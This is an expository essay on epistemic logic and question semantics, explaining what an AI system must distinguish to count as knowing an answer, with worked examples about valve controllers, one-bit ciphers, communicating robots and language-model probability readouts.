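# What an AI system must distinguish to count as knowing an answer

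## States, questions and knowing an answer

An AI system can answer a question correctly without being able to tell the right answer from the wrong ones. For example, a program that prints "B" for every question on a four-option test will get about a quarter of them right, if the correct letters are spread evenly. Few people would say that the program knows those answers. Nothing in the program differs between the questions where B is right and the questions where B is wrong.

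Logicians, economists and linguists define knowledge precisely in terms of the possibilities a knower can and cannot tell apart. On their account, knowing the answer to a question means being able to tell the actual situation from every possible situation in which a different answer would be true. The definitions need no mathematics beyond sets.

### States, partitions and questions

A state is one complete way the relevant part of the world might be. How much detail a state must include depends on the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) uses the example of a yard that may or may not contain a hen and may or may not contain a dog. This gives four possible states, which leave out the weather because it is irrelevant to the example. A proposition is the set of states in which it is true, so "There is a hen in the yard" is the set of the two states that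 include a hen.

A partition puts each state into exactly one group, called a cell. *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* (Groenendijk and Stokhof, 1984) treats a question as a partition in which each cell is one complete possible answer. "Is there a hen in the yard?" divides the four states into two cells of two, and "Which animals are in the yard?" divides them into four cells of one. The number of cells can grow quickly. If ten people might have come to a party, "Who came?" has 1,024 cells, since a complete answer settles whether each of the ten came.

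*Question meaning = resolution conditions* contrasts partition theories with theories that identify a question with a set of propositions that count as answers to it. In a partition theory, two states share a cell when the true complete answer is the same in both. The partition view is convenient for discussing knowledge because every state gets exactly one complete answer, so "the true answer" always refers to a single cell.

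One question is finer than another (a refinement of it) when each of its cells lies inside a cell of the other. Anyone who has the complete answer to the finer question therefore also has the answer to the coarser one. For example, anyone who can list the animals in the yard can say whether there is a hen. *The partition semantics of questions, syntactically* describes the finer question as distinguishing between more worlds. For Groenendijk and Stokhof, the coarsest question has a single cell, so it has only one possible answer and never really arises. The finest is "What is the world like?", which puts every state in its own cell.

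A second partition, which economists call the information partition, describes the knower. It groups together states that the knower cannot tell apart. In Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), a person learns which cell contains the true state and nothing more. Suppose a listener, Zoe, has sharp ears but cannot see over the fence into the encyclopedia's yard. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks, so Zoe's information partition has two cells, one for clucking and one for silence, and the dog makes no difference to it. Here, a knower tells two states apart when its own condition, called its local state, differs between them. A device can therefore tell two states apart even if the difference never affects its output.

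### The basic criterion

Write P(w) for the cell of the information partition that contains the state w, and Q(w) for the cell of the question that contains w, which is the true answer in w. The criterion is:

A system knows the answer to a question Q in state w if and only if Q has the same answer in every state the system cannot distinguish from w as it has in w. In symbols, this condition is P(w) ⊆ Q(w).

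Several writers describe the same test in different terms. For Aumann, a person knows an event (his word for a proposition) when the event includes the person's cell. For Groenendijk and Stokhof, information gives an answer when it falls wholly within one cell of the question. In *Beyond knowing that* (2016), the logician Yanjing Wang applies the idea to quantities, saying that someone knows the value of a term when the term has the same value in every world the person's information leaves open.

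A system knows the answer in every state when P(w) lies inside Q(w) for every w, which means the information partition is at least as fine as Q.

As a first answer, the criterion requires a system to distinguish the true state from every state in which the question has a different answer. The system doesn't need to distinguish the true state from others with the same answer, so Zoe can know about the hen while knowing nothing about the dog. Because the true state always belongs to its own cell, a system can never count as knowing something false, however firmly it asserts it.

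### Three valves

Suppose a plant has three valves, A, B and C, and exactly one is open. A sensor shows red when A is open and amber when B or C is. A controller, a small program, receives only the colour. Computer scientists say such a device knows things, without supposing that it reflects on anything. The controller's information partition groups the three possible states into two cells, {A} and {B, C}.

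| Open valve | Sensor | Valves the controller cannot rule out | Knows that A is open | Knows whether A is open | Knows which valve is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | amber | B, C | no | yes | no |
| C | amber | B, C | no | yes | no |

Knowing that A is open means knowing one proposition, which the controller can do only when that proposition is true. The two "no" entries in that column therefore don't indicate a defect in the sensor. Knowing whether A is open means knowing that it is open if it is, and knowing that it is not if it is not ("whether" has other readings, over which logicians differ). The question "Is A open?" has the same two cells as the information partition, so the controller knows its answer in all three states. The question "Which valve is open?" has three cells, and the amber light is compatible with two of them, so the controller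 doesn't know the answer when the light is amber.

"Is B open?" has the same form as "Is A open?", but the controller is less able to answer it. On red, the controller knows that B is closed, but on amber it does not know whether B is open, even when B is open.

An engineer who tests the controller only when A is open will find that it knows which valve is open, but will learn little about other days. Knowing the answer in one state requires only that the controller's cell in that state fit within a single answer to the question, whereas being able to know it in all states requires this of every cell in the information partition. A third colour on the sensor would achieve that, but a pressure gauge might not. Suppose the pressure can be high or low whichever valve is open. Including pressure doubles the number of states to six, and the gauge doubles the controller's cells from two to four,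 but B and C still share a cell at each pressure. The information partition now has more cells than the question's three, but it is still not at least as fine as the question, because the gauge separates states by pressure and not by whether B or C is open.

One more yes-or-no reading, on valve C, would be enough. Groenendijk and Stokhof point out that any question with more than one possible answer can be built by overlaying yes-or-no questions, and overlaying "Is A open?" and "Is C open?" gives "Which valve is open?" In *Toward a Dynamic Logic of Questions*, van Benthem and Minică (2012) keep the question and the information as separate partitions in one model, which makes such changes easy to follow. Asking a question subdivides only the question partition, while an announcement subdivides the information partition. A reading on C separates the case where B is open from the case where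 C is open in the controller's information, and the two partitions then coincide.

Whether a statement answers a question also depends on the information the questioner already has. "C is closed" does not by itself settle which valve is open, since A and B both remain possible. For a controller that already has an amber light, only B remains possible. Groenendijk and Stokhof build their theory around this dependence and hold that answerhood is fundamentally a matter of the questioner's information.

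If the controller prints "A" on red and "B" on amber, and the three valves are open equally often, it is right two times in three. Groenendijk and Stokhof distinguish having an answer, having a true answer and knowing an answer. Treating what the controller prints as what it believes gives an example of each. When C is open, the controller has a false answer. When B is open, it has a true answer but does not know it, because it would have had the same information if C were open. It knows the answer only when A is open. The controller would still get a perfect score on a test that included no case with C open.

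Under this criterion, the controller still does not know that B is open even when B is much more likely than C. Suppose A is open 50 percent of the time, B 49 percent and C 1 percent. Aumann computes the probability of an event, given someone's information, as the share of the cell's prior probability that falls on the event. On amber, the probability that B is open is therefore 0.49 / 0.50, or 98 percent, and the controller is right 99 times in 100 overall.

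The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the requirements of this interpretation very stringent, and many people will find them too severe. How severe they are depends on which states the modeller includes. If C is welded shut and the modeller leaves out the state in which it is open, the controller knows that B is open whenever the light is amber. If the modeller adds a state in which C is open and a fault turns the light red, the controller no longer knows which valve is open even when the light is red. Philosophers disagree about how remote a possibility must be before a modeller may leave it out.

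In the partition model, a system that does not know the answer to a question always knows that it does not know. When the light is amber, there are two states the controller cannot rule out, and in both it does not know which valve is open. By the criterion, it therefore knows that it does not know. The same is true of Zoe and the dog. This result holds for every partition and every question because the model assumes that "cannot be told apart from" sorts the states into non-overlapping groups. It does not show that real machines can recognize their own ignorance. A real controller may have no output indicating that it does not know which valve is open.

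### Where the criterion comes from

The modern formal study of knowledge goes back to the philosopher G. H. von Wright in 1951 and above all to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* of 1962, which interpreted knowledge through the possible worlds that an agent's information excludes and those it leaves open. The book's last chapter is about "knowing who". As Wang recounts, Hintikka distinguished knowing that someone fits a description from knowing of a particular person that they fit it. On amber, for example, the controller knows that some valve is open but does not know of any particular valve that it is open. Aumann came to partitions through a different problem. In a four-page statistics paper of 1976, he set out to define common knowledge exactly, where two people both know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. He used the definition to prove that two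 people who start from the same prior probabilities must end with the same probability for an event if their final probabilities are common knowledge between them. In 1984 Groenendijk and Stokhof, working on the meaning of interrogative sentences, treated questions as partitions too.

### How a language model produces an answer

The controller follows a rule that anyone can read. A language model produces its answer through a long numerical computation, and much of the evidence about what these models know consists of probabilities taken from that computation.

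A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, which developers train to predict how a text continues. Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network converts the tokens into lists of numbers and transforms the lists layer by layer; researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. At the end it produces one score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. A token t with score z(t) receives

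p(t) = exp(z(t)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary and T, the temperature, is a setting that the developer or user chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores, and a high one spreads it out. The software draws a token from this distribution, or simply takes the likeliest, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It stops when a token that marks the end of the reply comes up.

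The probability of a longer reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If "valve" has probability 0.5 as the first token and "B" has probability 0.6 after it, the probability that the reply begins "valve B" is 0.3.

These are probabilities of strings of text, and several strings can express one answer. "B", "valve B" and "the middle one" may all name the same valve. A tester therefore needs a readout, meaning any procedure that obtains an answer or a score from the system. The readout that needs the least computation lists the options in the prompt and compares the probabilities of their letters as the next token. Suppose the prompt describes the plant and the amber light, and the model gives 0.02 to "A", 0.30 to "B" and 0.10 to "C". The other 0.58 goes to tokens such as "The", which would open a longer reply. Dividing each letter's probability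 by their total of 0.42 yields 0.05, 0.71 and 0.24. The 0.71 is B's share among three letters in one prompt format, and a tester who forgets the division may mistake it for the model's overall probability of answering B. Another readout samples many complete replies and counts how many mean B, which requires a person or another model to judge each reply's meaning. The two readouts can give different results. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, so the probability of the final answer depends on which reasoning the model produced, and testers usually estimate it by repeated sampling.

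None of these numbers is automatically a probability in Aumann's sense. His formula requires a prior and a cell. Whoever sets up the valve model specifies both, but nobody specifies a language model's information partition in advance. Part of that partition is easy to find. If two situations lead to the same prompt, the same model computes the same scores for both, apart from small numerical differences between runs, so no readout at that point can separate them. When the prompts differ, the activations will almost always differ somewhere too, but finding out whether that difference is related to the answer takes further work.

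## Formal models of what a machine's state tells apart

The valve controller's information partition was easy to write down because the controller received only the colour of a light. Finding the partition of a machine with memory and several parts that exchange messages requires a general rule. It also requires deciding first what makes a machine count as knowing something. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasted two answers to that question.

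On the view then current in artificial intelligence, a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence stating that fact in a formal language whose symbols have fixed meanings, or if such a sentence follows from others in its memory by the rules of a suitable logic. The alternative, which Rosenschein called the situated-automata approach, treats knowledge as a matter of how the machine's state relates over time to the state of its environment. The logic is then a tool for the person analysing the machine, and the machine need not contain any of it.

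The two views can disagree about very simple devices. The valve controller stores no sentences, so on the first view it knows nothing about valves. On the second view, when the light is red, it knows that A is open, because its state is red only when A is open. Suppose a technician writes the sentence "Valve B is open" into another controller's memory at the factory, and nothing ever changes it. On the first view as Rosenschein describes it, this controller knows that B is open whether or not it is. A defender would presumably add that the sentence has to be true, but the controller would then still count as knowing that B is open whenever B happened to be open. On the second view it never knows this, since the sentence is in memory whichever valve is open.

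This kind of correlation requires very little machinery. In *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Provable Epistemic Properties*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) started from the gates and delays of a digital circuit, treated the machine's components as agents and reasoned about how information flowed among them. The circuit did not have to store any formulas.

### Runs, global states and local states

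*What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) gave the correlational view a general model. A system consists of an environment and some components, which may be processors, sensors, robots or people. At each moment, every component is in a local state, which holds whatever information the component has. The global state consists of the environment's state and all the local states. A run is one complete way the system could develop, with a global state for each time 0, 1, 2 and so on. The system is the set of its possible runs.

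The rule for knowledge is then:

A component knows a fact in global state s if the fact is true in every global state of the system where the component has the same local state as in s.

This gives the information partition, in which each cell contains the global states where the component has the same local state. In this section, a component discriminates two global states when its local state differs between them. For the plant, the global states are (A, red), (B, amber) and (C, amber), and the rule gives the same results as before.

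The rule is more useful where components have to know about each other. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, observed that network engineers already say that a sender knows a packet has arrived once it receives an acknowledgement, and can then safely discard the packet. Sergot (2008), in *‘Interpreted Systems’ and Epistemic Logic*, works through a small example. A sender has one bit, 0 or 1, to pass to a receiver over a line that may lose messages but never alters them. It sends the bit repeatedly until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver does nothing until the bit arrives and then sends acknowledgements forever. The system has six reachable global states. The table gives the three in which the bit is 0, and the other three mirror them.

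| What has happened | Sender's local state | Receiver's local state | Receiver knows the bit | Sender knows that the receiver knows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has arrived | 0 | empty | no | no |
| The bit has arrived | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| The acknowledgement has arrived | 0, acknowledged | 0 | yes | yes |

The sender's local state is the same in the first two rows, so the sender cannot tell whether the bit has arrived. In the third row it has received the acknowledgement, so it knows that the bit arrived. The receiver's local state is the same in the second and third rows, so the receiver never knows that the sender knows that the bit arrived. To change that, the sender would have to acknowledge the acknowledgement.

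### The properties that follow

Write Kφ for "the component knows φ". Four properties follow from the rule in a line or two each.

A component knows only truths (Kφ → φ), since the actual global state always belongs to its own cell.

A component knows what follows from its knowledge. If Kφ and K(φ → ψ), then Kψ, because if φ and φ → ψ both hold throughout a cell, so does ψ.

A component knows whatever is true in every global state of the system. This includes every truth of logic and everything the design guarantees, such as that exactly one valve is open.

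Finally, if a component knows φ, it knows that it knows φ, and if it does not know φ, it knows that it does not. This is because a component's knowledge depends only on which cell the global state is in, so it is the same in every state in that cell. The controller's knowledge of its own ignorance on amber is an example.

Logicians call the resulting axiom system S5. Fagin and colleagues note that if the systems under consideration are unrestricted, S5 is also complete, meaning that every formula true in all of them can be proved from its axioms.

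### Which states the designer admits

The rule quantifies over the global states "of the system", and the designer decides which states those are. In the welded-valve case, leaving out every run in which C is open shrinks the amber cell from {B, C} to {B}. The controller then knows that B is open, although its sensor and code have not changed.

Deleting states can only shrink cells. A component that knew some fact about the valves before the deletion therefore still knows it in the states that remain, and may know more. (Knowledge of ignorance can be lost, however. With C in the model, the controller knows on amber that it does not know which valve is open, and after the deletion that is no longer true.) A designer can therefore make a machine more knowledgeable on paper by leaving states out of the model. Whether this is legitimate depends on why the states are missing. C may be physically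 unable to open, or the designer may just never have seen it open, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

The choice is harder when the model covers a period of time. Suppose an engineer welds C shut at noon, and the model includes both the morning and the afternoon. If the controller has no clock and no record of the weld, an amber light puts it in the same local state in the afternoon as in the morning, when C might have been open. Under the rule, it does not know in the afternoon that B is open, although C can no longer open. It would know if its local state included a clock reading, provided that the weld takes place at noon in every run.

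Fischer and Immerman (1985), in *Foundations of Knowledge for Distributed Systems*, found that restricting attention to different sets of global states yields different definitions of knowledge. These definitions have fundamentally different properties, and each is appropriate for some purpose. So a claim that a machine knows something is incomplete unless it specifies which global states are considered.

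### Alice and Bob

Assumptions about the runs can also make an entire state of knowledge impossible. Fagin and colleagues give the example of two robots, Alice and Bob, who never forget anything. They observe the world separately and then exchange honest messages. Let p be "It is raining in San Francisco", and suppose that whether p is true is all there is to know about the environment. Could Alice be in the following position?

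- Alice does not know whether p is true.
- Alice knows that either p is true and Bob knows it, or p is false and Bob does not know that it is false.

This is consistent with S5, but the robots cannot reach such a state. If p were false, neither robot would know that it is false. Bob could truthfully tell Alice "I don't know p", and Alice, who knows that Bob would know p if it were true, could conclude that p is false. But two robots cannot discover the weather by talking to each other if neither had any information about it, so p must be true. The same reasoning applies in every global state where Alice has this local state, so p is true in all of them and Alice knows it, which contradicts the first condition.

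The argument fails if the story changes slightly. Let p be "The line between us is working", and let Alice send "Hello" over a working line. Bob receives it and so knows p. Alice cannot tell whether he received it, but she knows that if the line is working, he knows it is, and that if it is down, he cannot tell whether the line is down or Alice has sent nothing. The argument was supposed to rule out this state. The proof fails because it assumes Bob can send "I don't know p", but no message from him can arrive if p is false.

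The proof still fails if Bob has a separate, perfectly reliable line back to Alice. If p now concerns only the line from Alice to Bob, her "Hello" produces the same state of knowledge, and Bob's reply would certainly reach her. This time, the premise that the robots cannot jointly learn something about which they had no information beforehand is false. The arrival or loss of a message is evidence about the line, although it was not evidence about the rain.

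The state can also arise through forgetting. In the weather example, where p means "it is raining", suppose Alice knows that Bob never forgets p once he knows it but may forget that p is false. It is raining, and Bob knows it. He first sends "Either I know p or I know that p is false", and then "I don't know that p is false". As far as Alice can tell, either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is dry and he has forgotten that it is.

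Three assumptions together produce the impossibility: knowledge accumulates without loss, each robot's initial observations depend on the environment and not on what the other robot observes, and the environment has no influence on what happens afterwards, such as whether messages get through. Under these assumptions the possible global states have what Fagin and colleagues call the pasting property: if each robot's present local state could occur when it is raining, then both could occur together when it is raining. This property gives a shorter proof. If it is dry and Bob does not know that it is dry, his local state could also occur in rain. So could Alice's, since she does not know whether it is raining. By the pasting property, there is then a rainy global state in which both have their present local states, so Bob does not know that it is raining. This contradicts the assumption that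 Alice knows there is no such state.

The paper proves that dropping any one of the three assumptions makes every state of knowledge attainable in some system. Real machines seldom satisfy all three. Remembering every message generally requires unbounded memory, so the paper's standard example of a machine that forgets is one with finitely many local states, although such a machine can keep a complete record of a short enough exchange.

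### Knowledge the machine has not computed

Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge external. The designer ascribes it to a component to reason about the system, and the component cannot answer questions from it. Sergot makes the same point in terms of information. The component's local state contains enough information to settle whether the fact holds, but the component may not have done the reasoning.

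*Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) illustrates the difference with a network protocol in which machine A keeps sending a message to machine B until B acknowledges it. Before then, A may receive something from a third machine, C, that C could only have sent if B already had the message. By the rule, A now knows that B has it, but an ordinary program would keep sending because it checks only for the acknowledgement.

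The general complaint is that, under the rule, every component knows all the truths of logic and everything that follows from what it knows. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the problem of logical omniscience, and it goes back to Hintikka's 1962 book.

A one-bit cipher illustrates the rule. The message and the key are each one bit, and the ciphertext is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. A machine that holds only the ciphertext 1 cannot exclude either message, since the message may be 1 with key 0 or 0 with key 1. If the machine also holds the key 0, its local state occurs only when the message is 1. By the rule, it then knows the message, even if it has never compared the ciphertext with the key and has no instruction for doing so.

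In public-key cryptography, anyone can look up the function that encrypts a message, and the encrypted text determines the original. Halpern and colleagues accept that an eavesdropper without the secret key therefore has what they call implicit knowledge of the content, though it would probably be of no practical use. The secret key may be the factorization of a large number, and the scheme's security depends on the eavesdropper being unable to work it out in a reasonable time. Under this rule, the eavesdropper and the intended recipient have the same knowledge of the message, even though the purpose of encrypting it is to keep it from the eavesdropper.

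These models do even worse with arithmetic. The number 11,413 is 101 times 113 in every possible state, so they imply that the valve controller knows its factors, even though it has no access to numbers of any kind. In the terms of the previous section, "What are the factors of 11,413?" is a question with a single cell, the kind that for Groenendijk and Stokhof never really arises. Yet people often ask such questions, including of computers.

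How damaging this is depends on what the model is for. Fagin and colleagues concede that S5 may be wrong for human knowledge but consider its axioms uncontroversial for an external, information-based notion. That seems right when a designer wants to find out whether a protocol delivers enough information, but finding out whether a machine can give the answer requires a different notion. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the remaining task as balancing how idealized a model's agents are against what logical abilities they have.

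### Awareness

One reply to the problem keeps the rule for implicit knowledge and adds a requirement of awareness. In a logic that Fagin and Halpern proposed in the 1980s, each agent has at each state a set of sentences it is aware of, meaning that it can entertain them, whether or not they are true. Explicitly knowing a sentence means knowing it implicitly and being aware of it. The valve controller is aware of nothing about multiplication, so it does not count as explicitly knowing the factors of 11,413.

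Kubono and Tojo (2025) argue in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness* that the filter counts too much as explicit knowledge. In their example, two students sit a geometry exam with the question "Is angle x 30 degrees?" Each has learned every theorem she needs, and so knows them implicitly. One has all the theorems in mind. The other is not thinking of the theorem that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles not next to it, so she cannot complete the proof. But she is aware of the sentence "Angle x is 30 degrees", and it follows from what she implicitly knows, so by the definition she still explicitly knows the answer.

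Their repair relies on which states the agent can tell apart. An agent cannot distinguish two states that differ only in things she is unaware of. Let s be the intermediate step that the second student misses. In the actual state, s is true and the angle is 30 degrees. The second student cannot distinguish this from a state in which s is false and the angle is still 30 degrees, because she is unaware of s. Even an attentive agent could not distinguish that second state from a third in which s is false and the angle is something else. Together, these two confusions mean that the second student cannot exclude the third state, so she does not explicitly know the answer. The first student can distinguish the first state from the second, and does know the answer. On this account, a lack of awareness merges cells that the agent's information would have kept apart.

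Kubono and Tojo do not try to account for a chess player who knows the rules and sees the whole board but misses a checkmate. This player is aware of everything relevant but has not found the move among the many possible ones. Most of the failures that matter for ciphers and factoring are of this kind.

### Algorithmic knowledge

Halpern, Moses and Vardi include computation in their model by dividing a component's local state into an algorithm and the data it works on. Given a sentence φ and the data, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The component has algorithmic knowledge of φ if the algorithm returns "Yes". "No" means the component does not know φ (φ may still be true), and "?" means it cannot work out whether it knows φ.

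Two procedures, similar to the program that always prints "B", show why the algorithm has to be part of the local state. One always returns "Yes" and the other always returns "No". One of them gives the right answer to any yes-or-no question, and any machine could run either. Halpern and colleagues would not say that a machine therefore has a way of finding out the answer, unless it also knows which procedure to use.

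Two machines can now differ in their data, their algorithm or both. A naive blackjack player applies a simple rule to the cards in hand and on the table, while a card counter also remembers earlier rounds and has a better rule for using them. The boundary between data and algorithm is sometimes a matter of choice, since a decryption key can count as data or as part of the decryption procedure. Agents are no longer logically omniscient, because their algorithms need not derive the consequences of what they know. As *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* points out, an agent may explicitly know φ and "φ implies ψ" without explicitly knowing ψ.

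This definition is too weak to define knowledge, because an algorithm may return "Yes" to a false sentence. Halpern and colleagues say it captures belief, and they add two conditions. An algorithm is sound if, at every point of the system where the component uses it, it returns "Yes" only when the component has implicit knowledge of the sentence and "No" only when the component lacks it. An algorithm is complete if it never returns "?". When an algorithm is both sound and complete, algorithmic and implicit knowledge coincide. A sound algorithm that sometimes returns "?" gives a version of awareness, in which the component is aware of exactly the sentences that get a definite answer.

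Consider the one-bit cipher again, with ciphertext 1 and key 0, and put the sentence "The message is 1" to four different programs.

| Program | Output | Sound for this sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns "?" | ? | yes |
| Always returns "Yes" | Yes | no |
| Returns "Yes" if the ciphertext is 1, otherwise "?" | Yes | no |
| Returns "Yes" if ciphertext and key differ, otherwise "No" | Yes | yes |

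Three of the programs give the correct output here. To distinguish the last from the other two, we have to look at other states. For instance, when the ciphertext and key are both 1, the message is 0, but the second and third programs still return "Yes". Soundness therefore depends on all the admitted states, and the designer's choice of states matters as much as it did before. For example, the third program is sound in a model where the key is always 0.

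For arithmetic, even soundness is a weak test. A program that returns "Yes" to "11,413 is 101 times 113" and "?" to everything else is sound, because that sentence is true in every state of the world. The program may contain a method for multiplying or only a single stored line. To find out which, one would have to ask about other products, since varying the state of the world would not reveal the difference.

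The model also leaves out how long the computation takes. The algorithm delivers its output within one round of the system's activity, and a longer computation has to be spread over successive states. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, includes the amount of work in the definition. A system knows how to reach a given level of performance on a task if it can do so from its present state within a stated budget of work and a fixed limit on outside help. Take a machine whose only way of factoring is to try the primes in order. It reaches 101 on the twenty-sixth division, so it knows the factors of 11,413 with a budget of thirty divisions but not with a budget of ten. A machine with the factors in memory needs no divisions. Outside help is limited because a hint, such as "start at 97", would reduce the work.

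Sunehag adds that whether a language model counts as knowing something can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. People sometimes mean the trained weights alone, and sometimes the whole arrangement in which another program prompts the model, checks its drafts and makes it try again. With the wider boundary, the work of checking counts against the system's budget, and intermediate prompts are no longer outside help.

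The original rule still matters after these refinements, because a sound algorithm can return "Yes" only where implicit knowledge is already present. If the amber light covers both B and C, no program that receives only the colour can soundly report that B is open, however much it computes, and a designer can establish this before anyone writes the program. When the information is present, the algorithm determines whether the system can use it. For a neural network, the activations can serve as the local state, but the algorithm is then the readout the tester chose, and another readout may return a different answer from the same activations.

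## Logics of knowing whether, which and who

The rule for knowledge in the previous section applies to statements, such as "A is open". Someone testing a machine usually starts with a question and wants to find out whether the machine can answer it, whatever the answer is. Logicians have built separate operators for knowing whether, knowing which and knowing who. Most of this work uses the earlier models, in which an agent tells two states apart when its local state differs between them. The operators differ in which states the agent must tell apart.

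### Knowing whether

Write Kw p for "the agent knows whether p". With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the definition is

Kw p = Kp ∨ K¬p.

In *Knowing Whether*, Fan, Wang and van Ditmarsch (2013) define the same condition using states. Kw p holds when p has the same truth value in every state the agent considers possible. They give the example of a conference organizer who needs to know whether each invited speaker will come, which a firm refusal settles as well as a firm acceptance.

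Kw p and Kw ¬p are equivalent, since anyone who knows whether valve A is open also knows whether it is closed, whereas Kp and K¬p can never both be true. So we can't infer whether p is true just from the fact that someone knows whether p. If we also know that p is true, we can conclude that the person knows that p, because p has the same truth value in every state the person considers possible as in the actual one. Kp is therefore equivalent to "p and Kw p".

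This last step assumes that the actual state is always among those the agent considers possible. Fan and colleagues prove that without that assumption, Kw no longer determines K. Suppose p is true, one agent is certain of p and another is certain of ¬p. Both have a settled view on p, and no formula that uses only Kw is true of one agent and false of the other. So a tester who has shown that a system has a settled view has not yet shown that the view is right.

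As the previous section showed, an agent that knows p and knows "if p then q" also knows q. The corresponding principle for knowing whether (Kw) is false, and the valve controller is a counterexample when its light is amber. Let p be "A is open" and q be "B is open". In logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false.

| State the controller cannot rule out | p | if p then q | q |
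|---|---|---|---|
| B is open | false | true | true |
| C is open | false | true | false |

The columns for p and "if p then q" are constant, so the controller knows whether p and whether (if p then q). The column for q varies, so the controller does not know whether q. Fan and colleagues use a countermodel of the same shape, with p false in both states.

The principle can fail only when the agent knows that p is false. If the agent knew that p was true, "if p then q" would have the same truth value as q throughout its cell, so knowing whether one held would mean knowing whether the other did. Fan and colleagues also prove a converse. If an agent knows that p is false and is ignorant about something, the principle fails for some q. Someone who knew which questions the controller could settle, but not its answers, could therefore work out that it knows A is closed.

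Knowing whether a statement is true does not guarantee knowing whether its logical consequences are true, either. "A is open" implies "A or B is open", but on amber the controller knows whether the first is true but not whether the second is. A correct "no" to a specific question can leave a more general one unsettled, so a doctor who has ruled out measles may not know whether the patient has a virus.

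### Knowing whether A or B

The sentence "Bob knows whether Mary is French or Italian" has at least two readings. On the yes-or-no reading, Bob can answer "Is Mary either French or Italian?" He may be able to say "yes" without knowing which she is. On the other reading, which linguists call the alternative reading, the expected answer is "French" or "Italian". *Knowing whether A or B* (Aloni, Égré and de Jager, 2008) compares several analyses of the sentence. Let p be "Mary is French" and q be "Mary is Italian".

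- The yes-or-no reading is K(p ∨ q) ∨ K¬(p ∨ q).
- The simplest analysis of the alternative reading is Kp ∨ Kq, so Bob knows that she is French or knows that she is Italian.
- A stricter analysis requires Bob to know that she has exactly one of the two nationalities, and which one. With ∧ for "and", this is K(p ∧ ¬q) ∨ K(q ∧ ¬p).
- The partition analysis, which follows Groenendijk and Stokhof, requires Bob to know which of four answers is true: "French only", "Italian only", "both" or "neither".

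The analyses give different results when Mary is German or has both nationalities.

| Case | Yes-or-no | Kp ∨ Kq | Exactly one | Four-cell partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary is German, and Bob knows she is neither French nor Italian | true | false | false | true |
| Mary has both nationalities, and Bob knows it | true | true | false | true |
| Mary has both, and Bob knows only that she is French | true | true | false | false |

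In the German case, Bob can give the correct and complete answer "neither", so it would be odd to say that he does not know. This counts against both Kp ∨ Kq and the exactly-one analysis. The exactly-one analysis also gives the wrong result when Bob knows that Mary has both nationalities.

In the last case, Bob would answer "French", which is true but incomplete. Aloni and colleagues say only that it is not obvious that he knows. They are more confident about a variation in which Bob also wrongly believes that Mary is not Italian. His full answer would then be "French and not Italian", and they would be reluctant to call this knowledge, although Kp ∨ Kq is still true. They favour the partition analysis, which gives an acceptable result in every case.

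The partition analysis is equivalent to knowing whether p and knowing whether q. Written out, Kw p ∧ Kw q is

(Kp ∨ K¬p) ∧ (Kq ∨ K¬q).

Taking one option from each bracket gives four combinations, such as Kp ∧ K¬q. In these models, knowing two things separately is the same as knowing their conjunction, so this combination is equivalent to K(p ∧ ¬q), or "Bob knows that she is French and not Italian". The other three combinations give "Italian and not French", "both" and "neither". Bob therefore has to distinguish the actual state from every state that differs in whether Mary is French or whether she is Italian.

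The exactly-one analysis still has some appeal, because people who ask "Is Mary French or Italian?" generally assume that she is one and not both. Aloni and colleagues treat this as an assumption that comes with asking the question, not as part of what it takes to know the answer. Leaving out the states in which Mary has both nationalities or neither builds the assumption into the model. All three analyses of the alternative reading then agree, and the yes-or-no reading becomes trivial because everyone knows that she is one or the other.

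Leaving states out of the model makes knowledge easier to attain, as with the welded valve. Suppose Bob knows only that Mary is not Italian. If the model includes a state in which she is German, he does not know whether she is French or Italian, but he does if the model omits that state. Speakers disagree about such cases, and Aloni and colleagues discuss one about a face on television in which the knowledge claim can seem true, false or neither.

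### One correct answer or all of them

Questions with "which", "who" or "where" can have several correct answers at once. Suppose three shops, Newstopia, Cellulose City and Paperworld, may or may not sell Italian newspapers, which gives eight possible states. In fact Newstopia and Cellulose City sell them and Paperworld does not. A tourist who asks where to buy one needs the name of a single shop, but a publisher studying the market needs the complete list. Linguists call these the mention-some and mention-all readings. Wang (2017), in *A New Modal Framework for Epistemic Logic*, writes them as follows, where φ(x) means here that shop x sells Italian newspapers:

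- Mention-some: ∃x Kφ(x), or "there is an x such that the agent knows that φ(x)".
- Mention-all: ∀x (Kφ(x) ∨ K¬φ(x)), or "for every x, the agent knows whether φ(x)".

The mention-all formula applies knowing-whether to each shop, so it corresponds to the partition that puts each of the eight states in its own cell. To satisfy it, the agent has to tell the actual state from the other seven. An agent who satisfies the mention-some formula by knowing that Newstopia sells the papers only has to tell the actual state from the four in which Newstopia does not sell them.

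The mention-some reading does not fit the partition account of questions. "Newstopia sells them" and "Cellulose City sells them" can both be true, so these answers cannot be cells of one partition. The criterion from the first section must therefore change slightly to require that the agent's own cell lie inside at least one of the answers.

One view is that the questioner's purpose determines which reading applies. Moyer and Syrett (2018) give the example of a food blogger who has come to town to review its coffee. This purpose requires a full list of the local coffee places, so a report that Mary knows the answer is true only if what she can tell the blogger serves that purpose. On this view, a person may know the answer for one questioner but not for another, even with the same information.

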